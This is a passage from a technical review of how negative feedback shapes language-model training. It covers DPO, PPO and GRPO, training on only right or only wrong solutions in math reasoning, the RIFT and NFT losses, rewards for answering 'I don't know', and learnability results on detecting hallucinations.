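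In PPO and GRPO, by contrast, the positive terms moved the model towards the endpoints at every stage, and the negative terms moved it away. In PPO the two nearly cancelled, leaving a slightly negative total even though neither gradient was small. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the negative term sustains exploration by keeping the model from settling on the responses it currently produces most often. They caution that the scores do not show whether the model goes on to find better responses.

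A simpler explanation may be that, in PPO and GRPO, good and bad samples both come from the current model and have its style and vocabulary, which the endpoints largely share. Making any sample more or less likely would then tend to change the endpoints' probabilities in the same direction, whether or not this helps exploration.

On-policy data cannot fully explain the contrast with DPO. When the team ran DPO on fresh pairs from the current model, the roles again switched partway through. They also tested on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model's probabilities determine which of the student's own tokens to raise or lower. In that test, the negative term pointed towards the endpoints throughout. The source of the judgement seems to affect the role of the negative term more than the source of the responses does, though each test was a single run.

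### Adjusting the negative term during training

The latest methods give the negative term its own weight and vary it. GAW-PO varies the weight from token to token. Wang and colleagues' controlled DPO varies it during training, multiplying the positive term by $2(1-\lambda_t)$ and the negative term by $2\lambda_t$ as $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1.

The Qwen model's win rate against its SFT version was 72.1% with ordinary DPO and between 83.6% and 87.9% with several of these schedules. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate was 67.1% with ordinary DPO and between 69.5% and 77.5% with the schedules. GPT-5.5 judged the replies, and the scores were not corrected for length, so longer replies could account for part of the gain.

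The reason for the improvement is less clear. In the selected Qwen schedule, the model trained only on chosen responses for the first 100 steps and only against rejected ones after step 200. Yet in separate tests, removing the negative term early in training lowered the win rate, and so did removing the positive term late in training. Wang and colleagues had taken those drops as evidence that each term usefully restrains the other. Unlike the tests, the schedule doubles the remaining term and changes over gradually. The team also scored the early test partway through training. The results can therefore both be right, but they do not show that the schedule works by matching each term to its role.

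The evidence for PPO and GRPO is weaker still. Wang and colleagues report higher scores for their controlled versions on every model and task. But the schedule they selected for PPO on the Qwen model weakened the negative term by at most 1%, and the one for GRPO on function calling by at most 0.1%. Changes that small are unlikely to produce a real improvement, and with three runs per setting, chance differences between runs are a more plausible explanation.

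## Learning from wrong solutions in mathematics and reasoning

Mathematics allows a cleaner test than conversation of whether to ignore or penalise wrong solutions. A program can compare a solution's final answer with the known one, so the verdict does not depend on a judge's taste. The developer can also sample every solution from the model being trained. RFT, which discards wrong solutions, and GRPO, which penalises them, can then start from the same samples and verdicts.

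However, the check covers only the final answer, so it may mark a solution wrong for one mistake in ten steps, or mark a solution right despite mistakes that did not affect the answer.

*DeepSeekMath* included an early version of this test by comparing Online RFT with GRPO, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the penalties because GRPO also used graded scores. Shao and colleagues also found that training on fresh samples was valuable, since Online RFT overtook RFT, which used a fixed set.

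### Finding the step that went wrong

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, used wrong solutions to locate mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on this data. Test error fell slowly as the number of synthetic problems $D$ grew, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH.

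For RFT, the team sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the SFT model and kept up to four correct ones. Training on these performed as well as SFT on about twice as many problems. Adding more self-generated solutions to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant or mistaken steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. When they inserted such steps into the RFT data, the resulting model did worse than the SFT model that had generated the solutions.

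Wrong solutions can show which steps cause the failure. After each step of a wrong solution, the team had the SFT model complete the rest several times and estimated the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed. The critical step is the first one at which this chance reaches its lowest value. Suppose a single attempt would succeed 60% of the time after the first step, 50% after the second and 0% after the third. The chances for five attempts are 99%, 97% and 0%, so the third step is critical. Allowing five attempts keeps the method from marking a step as critical when the model can usually recover from it, since a 20% chance of success on one attempt becomes 67% over five.

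The team then ran DPO with a correct solution as the chosen response and the wrong solution, cut off just after the critical step, as the rejected one. Training therefore doesn't penalise the steps after the mistake, although it still lowers the probability of the correct steps before it. On both benchmarks, the method matched the performance of SFT trained on about eight times as many synthetic problems. Ordinary DPO, which pairs whole solutions, did not improve on the SFT model.

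The eight-fold figure refers to the number of problems and leaves out the computing needed to generate several wrong solutions to each problem and many completions of each solution. The gain in accuracy is also smaller than one might expect from that figure, because the SFT curves are flat. If they are simple power laws, eight times as many problems would remove about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

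Setlur and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the method. The advantage $A_i$ of step $i$ is the change in the chance of success that the step brings about. Under certain conditions, DPO has the same optimum as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sft}}}\Big[\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

The theorem assumes that the two responses in a pair share an opening sampled from the SFT model and differ only in the next step. It also assumes that the rejected step is sampled from that model, and that the probability of drawing a given step as the chosen one depends, through the sigmoid, on its advantage minus the rejected step's. The practical method does not meet these conditions, because its chosen solution need not share an opening with the wrong one.

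The theorem's objective is SFT on the model's own steps, with a positive weight on every step, including steps in wrong solutions. So in the ideal case, the benefit comes from knowing which steps reduce the chance of success, and a developer could use that knowledge without a negative term.

### Training only on successes or only on failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied learning from right and wrong solutions separately. They gave right solutions a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, then trained on only the right solutions (positive-only) or only the wrong ones (negative-only). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, sampling eight new solutions to each problem, and tested the models on MATH and two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

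They measured success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right, averaged over the problems. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. To reduce noise, researchers sample $n$ solutions to each problem, with $n\ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@8, while the second scores 30% on pass@1 and 94% on pass@8. A model can score high at large $k$ only if it keeps some probability on a right solution to almost every problem.

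The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the last row, right solutions have a tenth the weight of wrong ones.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
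| Negative-only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| Both, successes at 0.1 | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Negative-only training came within about two points of the best pass@1 on every test, although it never directly raised the probability of a correct solution. Its pass@256 was at least as high as the starting model's. Positive-only training improved pass@1 by a similar amount but lowered pass@256 on all three tests. On MATH, it already scored below the starting model at four attempts (81.6 versus 83.7). The AIME figures deserve less weight because that test has 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7 and 53.3 is two problems.

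Qwen3-4B has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this mode off. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 and GRPO to 93.9, close to the 94.5 that the model scores with the mode on. Positive-only training brought no improvement. They suggest that it strengthened the model's current way of answering and weakened better ones that the model rarely used.

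Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are, stayed near its starting level under negative-only training and fell quickly under positive-only training. Zhu and colleagues explain this through the gradients. Raising the probability of one right solution lowers that of all the others, including other right ones. When a wrong solution is penalised instead, its lost probability goes to alternatives the model already favours. Penalties also do little harm to ordinary language, since a token with a probability of 0.99 receives a downward push of only 0.01, and the updates stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem.

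This account is incomplete, because penalising a model's own errors moves it, on average, in the same direction as rewarding its successes. If $p$ is the probability that the model solves a problem, Zhu and colleagues' loss for rewarding successes is $-p$ and their loss for penalising errors is $1-p$, so the two differ only by a constant. With unlimited samples, both kinds of training would produce the same model, with the same diversity, so the difference in their results still needs explaining.

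Sampling only eight solutions per problem is probably part of the reason positive-only training reduces the variety of a model's solutions. Suppose a model always solves a problem and uses two methods equally often. In a batch of eight correct solutions, five might use the first method and three the second. If each sample moves the logits by 0.1 times its gradient, positive-only training changes the methods' probabilities from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.45. The first method is then more likely to dominate the next batch too, and nothing in the training corrects the imbalance. Over many batches, chance can eliminate a correct method. Negative-only training makes no update on this problem because there are no wrong solutions to penalise. Problems that the model always solves become more common as it improves.

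The implementation also treats the two halves differently. The losses divide by solution length and limit how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates, and both steps break the exact equality. The comparison with PPO and GRPO is even less exact, because those runs had a KL penalty and the positive-only and negative-only runs did not.

After hundreds of updates with negative-only training, the model began to get worse. Keeping the right solutions at a tenth of their usual weight prevented this decline and gave the best or nearly the best results in most of the table.

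### When the model is rarely right

Qwen models are unusually good at mathematics before any reinforcement learning. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether negative-only training also works where a model starts out weak. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics and on synthetic logic puzzles, for 300 steps each. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out problems whose samples are all right or all wrong. In the other two conditions, they masked either the right or the wrong solutions when computing the update. SynLogic contains puzzles like those used in training, BBH is a broader set of reasoning tasks, and KOR Logic tests rules that a model is unlikely to have seen. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

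| Model and test | Before training | Both halves | Negative-only | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen, KOR Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 34.2 | 43.3 |

On the logic tests in the table, negative-only training either failed to improve results or made them worse, while positive-only training improved them substantially. Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when a model is already competent at a task, which they judge by pass@k, and that positive-only training is more robust when the model is not.

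Llama's results in mathematics do not fit this rule. Wu and colleagues class the combination of Llama and mathematics as weak, but negative-only training scored slightly higher than positive-only training on MATH500 and on AMC problems (24.7 against 23.6 on AMC). The two tied on AIME 2024. The evidence for positive-only training therefore comes from the logic puzzles, on which both models started close to zero.

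A calculation shows why starting close to zero matters. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, subtracting the mean score gives a right solution a coefficient of $1-p$ and a wrong one $-p$, before any rescaling. Because these weights are unequal, the successes supply a share $1-p$ of the average update and the failures supply a share $p$:

$$\nabla_\theta p=\underbrace{(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta p}_{\text{from successes}}+\underbrace{p\,\nabla_\theta p}_{\text{from failures}}$$

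Failures account for 90% of the average update on a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, but only 2% on a problem that it solves 2% of the time. If Wu and colleagues kept DAPO's coefficients when they masked the right solutions, as their description suggests, negative-only training on the puzzles removed nearly all of the useful signal and kept most of the noise. An optimiser that rescales small updates would then have amplified that noise. Llama's mathematics results are also consistent with this explanation, since the model already solved about a third of the MATH500 problems.

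A low success rate also makes penalties less informative in a more direct way. When a model is nearly always wrong, penalising one wrong solution mostly shifts probability to other wrong solutions. Negative-only training slowed the loss of entropy on the logic puzzles too, so the model's answers stayed varied, but few of them were right.

### Mistakes inside successful solutions

RFT copies everything in a successful solution, including steps that did not contribute to the success. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this in an artificial task where a program can check every step. They pretrained a small model on chains of rewriting rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time would exceed that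 limit on the hardest strings, so the model had to combine steps, for instance by replacing "bae" directly with "a".

The reward was 1 if the steps were in the right format and ended in the target letter. It did not depend on whether each step followed the rules, so a model could earn the reward with an invalid shortcut. RFT improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and ended well ahead, especially on the hardest strings. The pretrained model had solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

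RFT did not fail for lack of experimentation. It produced plenty of combined steps, but many of them were invalid, whereas GRPO's were increasingly valid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by considering a feature of a solution, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and the feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO raises or lowers the feature according to the sign of

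$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is $\tfrac12-1=-\tfrac12$, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. RFT trains on the success that contains it and discards the two failures that would have counted against it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues gave GRPO and RFT the same problems, group size, batch size, optimiser and KL penalty. They list two remaining differences, which are that RFT discards failures and that its update is supervised rather than a policy gradient. The second difference also changes how much each success counts, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. When $n$ of the $G$ solutions in a group succeed, each success has a coefficient of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$ in GRPO, compared with 1 in RFT.

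| Successes out of four | Coefficient of each success, GRPO | Total for the problem, GRPO | Total for the problem, RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

RFT thus gives the most weight to problems the model already solves reliably, while GRPO gives them none. Because 60% of the training problems were in the easiest group, this difference in weighting could explain much of RFT's plateau on the hard problems, even if the penalties contributed nothing. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability, and the supervised loss has no such limit. A third condition, with GRPO's coefficients for the successes and zero for the failures, would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the weighting. The weighting is a less convincing explanation for the invalid shortcuts, because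 a positive weight on a successful solution never directly lowers the probability of the shortcuts in it.

The advantage also depends on the groups being small. Abdulsalam and colleagues note that with unlimited fresh samples, the first RFT update would point in the same direction as the policy gradient. A useless shortcut would then not be reinforced on average, even if it appeared in some successes. With four attempts at each problem, a shortcut can be reinforced by chance, and the failures help to correct for this.

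The team found similar combined steps when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. At each of four difficulty levels, the model trained with GRPO solved between 4 and 27 of the 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. The experiment did not include RFT, so we cannot tell how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the penalties.

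### Putting failures into a supervised loss

Other researchers have tried to keep the simplicity of RFT while also using the failures. Reward-informed fine-tuning, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, trains on a fixed set of samples from the starting model and needs no reference model. With the team's usual rewards of 1 and −0.2, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+0.2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

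The first term is the RFT loss. The second penalises the probability of a wrong solution, not its logarithm, so the loss has a lower bound.

This makes the penalty stable but may also make it negligible. The gradient coefficient of a wrong solution is $-0.2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is about $-1.4\times10^{-10}$ for a solution of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The coefficient of a right solution is 1. Liu and colleagues write the formula for whole responses, so taken literally it is RFT with a penalty too small to matter. Applying it to each token separately would give a noticeable penalty.

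They still report sizeable gains over RFT. The table shows average percentage accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with training problems from MATH or from NuminaMath, a larger collection.

| Model | RFT, MATH | RIFT, MATH | RFT, NuminaMath | RIFT, NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.8 | 48.7 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.4 | 44.3 | 39.0 | 42.9 |

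The RFT runs used a learning rate five times as high as the RIFT runs, and different training software. The largest gap between RIFT and RFT, 11.4 points, comes from a weak RFT result. The same model scored 10 points higher with RFT on NuminaMath, although it had fewer right solutions to learn from there. On a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, RFT lowered the average from 43.0 to 37.9, which could be another sign of an unsuitable learning rate. Changing the reward for wrong solutions from −0.2 to −0.8 only moved RIFT's accuracy from 37.5 to 37.2. If the penalty were responsible for the gains, making it four times as strong should probably have had a larger effect. A run with the penalty set to zero and everything else unchanged would show whether the gains depend on it.

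Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), which Chen, Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning*, derives its penalty from maximum likelihood. Suppose the model that generates the samples, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, solves a problem with probability $p$. Its solutions are then a mixture of right ones, with distribution $\pi_+$, and wrong ones, with distribution $\pi_-$:

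$$\pi_{\text{old}}=p\,\pi_++(1-p)\,\pi_-\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_-=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}-p\,\pi_+}{1-p}$$

Training aims to turn the model into $\pi_+$, which is also the target of RFT. But a candidate for $\pi_+$ implies a particular $\pi_-$, and the wrong solutions are evidence about that. NFT therefore maximises the likelihood of the right solutions under the model and of the wrong solutions under the distribution that the model implies for them. For a wrong solution, the loss is

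$$-\log\frac{1-p\,\rho}{1-p},\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

The gradient coefficient of the wrong solution is $-p\rho/(1-p\rho)$. At the first update, when $\rho=1$, this is $-\tfrac13$ if the model solves the problem a quarter of the time, and $-7$ if it solves it seven times out of eight. The loss therefore penalises a mistake much more on a problem the model usually solves than on a hard one. As training makes the wrong solution less likely, $\rho$ falls and the penalty shrinks, so this loss also has a lower bound.

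GRPO's coefficients for correct and incorrect solutions have the same ratio as NFT's. At a success rate of a quarter they are 1.73 and −0.58, or 1 and $-\tfrac13$ after dividing by 1.73. Chen, Zheng and colleagues show that, apart from the weight on each problem, NFT and GRPO are equivalent when every update uses fresh samples. They report that NFT clearly outperformed RFT on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and matched or exceeded GRPO and DAPO. Since NFT and RFT have the same target, training on failures must help by making better use of a limited number of samples.

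### Which failures are worth penalising

A model gains little from penalties on a problem that it never solves. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding the components of GRPO one at a time to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Most of GRPO's advantage came from dropping problems whose samples were all wrong, while normalising the rewards contributed little. RFT, which drops those problems automatically, performed nearly as well as GRPO, although GRPO overtook it later in training as RFT's entropy fell.

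This is consistent with the success of negative-only training on Qwen. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain no right solution. Penalising all eight only pushes the model towards other attempts, and its next most likely ones are usually wrong too. If the model solves the problem 98% of the time, 85% of groups contain no wrong solution, but a single failure in one of the remaining groups is an example of one of the few errors left to correct.

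Developers therefore have good reason to penalise failures on problems that the model often solves, particularly if they plan to sample many solutions later and want the model to keep using several methods. On problems that it rarely solves, most of the weight should go to the rare successes, and if every sampled solution fails, developers need an easier problem or a correct solution from another source. It also helps to locate the mistake in a long solution before penalising it, because a penalty on the whole solution makes its correct steps less likely too. Over hundreds of updates, penalties can eventually damage the model, but even a small reward for success can prevent this.

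## What demonstrations cannot tell a model about its own mistakes

The best response to a factual question depends on the model, unlike the correctness of a solution to a mathematics problem. A model that knows the answer should give it, and one that does not should say so. A demonstration contains the right answer but does not show whether the model in training already knew it. Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that SFT therefore teaches models to make things up.

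### Guessing from memory

Yoav Goldberg developed this argument from a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The argument applies only to questions that a model must answer from memory, not to creative writing or tasks that come with a source text. If the model has already learned the demonstrated answer, SFT teaches it to use what it has learned. If it has not, it may memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good. But developers want training to generalise, and in general such an example teaches the model to give confident answers that it has not learned. In Schulman's example, as reported by The Decoder, a model has never come across the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. Fine-tuning it on the answer "Solo" teaches it to answer such questions whether or not it has learned the answers.

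The SFT loss favours guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to ten equally likely answers. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the ten, the right answer has a probability of 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. If it never says "I don't know", the right answer has a probability of 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. Because the demonstrators knew the answer, the data has no examples with "I don't know" as the target to offset this difference.

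In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer, and invented answers usually score badly. Goldberg's definition of reinforcement learning covers any method that scores a model's own answers, which would include RFT. But RFT would still train on lucky guesses and discard any "I don't know" unless the developer counted that as a good response.

Goldberg saw a difficulty for reinforcement learning too, because a model that never says "I don't know" gives the developer no such replies to reward. He suggested starting with some SFT on these replies, then giving right answers a high reward, abstentions a fairly low one and wrong answers a strong penalty. Schulman similarly proposed using SFT to teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He doubted that ordinary RLHF was precise enough for this, because a reward model trained on rankings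 predicts which answer is better but gives little indication of how much better. The people ranking answers may also lack the information to spot an error.

Goldberg predicted from this argument that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would invent answers to questions that ChatGPT could answer but it could not, and might decline questions that it could have answered.

One reader of the post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, the SFT models made things up less often than the RLHF models. Another replied that this was true only at the largest size. The objection counts against Goldberg only if the models made those errors when answering from memory. Another reader objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights would simply add the new fact to its knowledge.

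### What new facts do to old ones

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the conjecture by varying the share of SFT examples that contained facts new to the model. The model could learn these examples, but much more slowly than ones that matched its existing knowledge, and its tendency to give false answers rose linearly as it learned them.

These results do not establish that the model learned a habit of guessing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes most of the damage to interference between similar facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that a place called "Loc_fcfb42" was in Greece had no such effect, even with many such facts in the training data. Both names were new to the model, so if learning unfamiliar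 facts had taught it to guess, both should have caused errors. Self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's existing output distribution, reduced the errors while still allowing the model to learn new facts. Similarly, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly damaged what the model had learned about others in pretraining. Mixing old facts into the new data only partly prevented this.

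Interference explains why a model starts to fail on questions that it could once answer. Goldberg's argument also covers questions that the model could never answer. On those it can only guess or abstain, and protecting its stored knowledge would not teach it to abstain.

### Fitting "I don't know" to what the model knows

Developers can find out what a model knows by asking it each question many times and checking the answers. Goldberg thought that SFT could not teach a model to abstain correctly because developers lack this knowledge. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" before running ordinary SFT. This method, called R-Tuning, uses negative feedback on the model's own answers to choose its labels, but its loss has no negative term. *TruthRL* also tested a form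 of RFT that trained on the model's own reasoning, selecting samples that ended in the right answer or, for questions the model could not answer, in "I don't know".

They compared these methods with GRPO under two rewards. The binary reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The ternary reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p-1$ under both, so answering is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero under the binary reward, but only when $p$ is above one half under the ternary reward.

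GRPO estimates this from the model's own samples. Suppose that one of eight responses is right, three are abstentions and four are wrong. The mean ternary reward is −0.375, so each abstention has a coefficient of 0.375, before any rescaling, and becomes more likely. If four are right, three are abstentions and one is wrong, the mean is 0.375 and each abstention has a coefficient of −0.375. The same abstention therefore becomes more or less likely depending on how well the model answers that question. GRPO penalises abstention only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues say it does so in every group that contains a right answer.

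The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the models answered without looking anything up.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0.0 |
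| RFT with abstentions | 31.7 / 56.8 / 11.5 | 23.8 / 48.4 / 27.8 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 |
| RLHF | 20.7 / 57.8 / 21.5 | 21.8 / 62.5 / 15.7 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

SFT on reference answers eliminated abstentions and increased wrong answers, much as Goldberg predicted. R-Tuning reversed both effects, so SFT can teach abstention if the labels reflect what the model knows, but R-Tuning also removed many right answers. It taught Llama to abstain, but not very selectively. Llama abstained about as often as it did after GRPO with the ternary reward, but only 37% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 60% after GRPO.

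R-Tuning's labels may be partly responsible. They counted a question as known if at least one of 256 answers was right, so R-Tuning trained the model to answer some questions that it would nearly always get wrong. The labels were also fixed, whereas GRPO kept re-estimating what the model knew during training. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having a negative term.

The two GRPO runs are easier to compare, because they differ only in the reward for abstaining. Both penalised wrong answers, but the binary reward eliminated abstention as thoroughly as SFT did. Reinforcement learning does not by itself teach a model to abstain, nor does training on preferences. RLHF left both models giving slightly more wrong answers than before training, which fits Schulman's doubts about rankings.

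Wei and colleagues' main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0. Without retrieval, Llama averaged 10.5 and Qwen 5.7 with the ternary reward, and no other method in the table scored above 0 for either model. But on the hardest of the four tests, Llama scored −7.7 and Qwen −1.7, so both would have scored higher by never answering.

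Other experiments also suggest that the reward for abstaining is hard to set. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing it involved a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding wrong answers, and that SFT on abstentions beforehand could help if applied carefully. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the reward during GRPO, but reported better results than with a fixed ternary reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. Abstention learned through SFT may also be fragile. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that it generalises poorly to other domains and that later fine-tuning can erode it.

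### Checking answers instead of changing the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a second component to decide which of its answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. It scores a right answer $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and an abstention 0, where $\tau$ is a confidence threshold. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above $\tau$. At $\tau=0.85$, one mistake cancels out more than five right answers.

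To train the selector, the team sampled four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and marked all 8,000 answers right or wrong. The selector learned to predict those marks from the question and the answer. The selector used negative feedback, but nothing lowered the probability of wrong answers in the model that generated them. For comparison, a simpler filter used the original model's estimate of whether each answer was right, adjusted on 500 other questions.

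The selector showed answers to more of the new TriviaQA questions than the filter did (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of those answers were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). Four variants of reinforcement learning produced no consistent gains, but each had only 504 training questions, so this is weak evidence about larger runs. On NQ-Open, a different question set, the selector scored better than the filter but worse than always abstaining.

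### Learning where the truth ends

Goldberg's post also contains a more theoretical argument. A teacher who only gives demonstrations can mislead a learner by withholding important examples. A learner that can propose its own answers and be told whether they are right avoids this problem, if the teacher is truthful.

E. Mark Gold studied a related problem in 1967. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to false statements. In Gold's setting, a language is a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. The teacher presents strings from the target one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually present every one. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the target "in the limit" if from some point on it always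 names the right language.

Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. A teacher can defeat any learner by repeating 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then repeating 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the target may be the finite set shown so far, which it has failed to identify. No positive example can rule out a guess that is too large. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the teacher eventually shows every positive whole number, and the learner has guessed a wrong, finite set infinitely often.

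Negative examples can show a learner that its guess is too broad. If the teacher also presents numbers outside the target and labels them as such, the learner can guess "all whole numbers" until it sees one. It then guesses the set that ends just before the smallest number labelled as outside. If the target is {1, 2, 3}, the learner guesses correctly once it sees 4 labelled as outside.

Karbasi and colleagues treat each language as the set of true statements in one possible world. A detector receives true statements and can check whether a language model would produce any given statement. It must eventually decide correctly whether the model produces any false statements. They prove that, for any list of candidate languages, such a detector exists if and only if a learner can identify the target language from positive examples.

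The proof shows that this kind of detection is possible exactly when the true language can be identified from positive examples. A detector that can identify the true language can compare the model's statements with it. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify the true language. True examples eventually rule out every candidate language that omits a true statement. The learner also runs the detector on the remaining candidates, treating each as a language model's output, and this eventually rules out those that contain a false statement. Identification from positive examples is impossible for most collections of languages, so this kind of detection is impossible for them too.

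Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example that does not work. They claim that no detector exists when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But a learner can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. If the target is the even numbers, the divisor will be 2 by the time the number 2 appears. The target is therefore identifiable and a detector exists, though this mistake does not affect the theorem.

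With labelled false statements, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector reports a hallucination if the model would produce any statement labelled false so far. It never raises a false alarm when the model produces no false statements, and if the model does produce one, that statement is eventually labelled and the detector is right from then on.

Producing true statements is easier than recognising all the false ones. Karbasi and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, if the languages are infinite, a learner given only positive examples can always eventually produce only new, valid strings. In the example with multiples, a learner that has seen the number 6 can safely produce 12, 18 and 24, whichever candidate is the target. If the target is the even numbers, a learner that produces only multiples of 6 makes no mistakes, but it never produces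 2 or 4.

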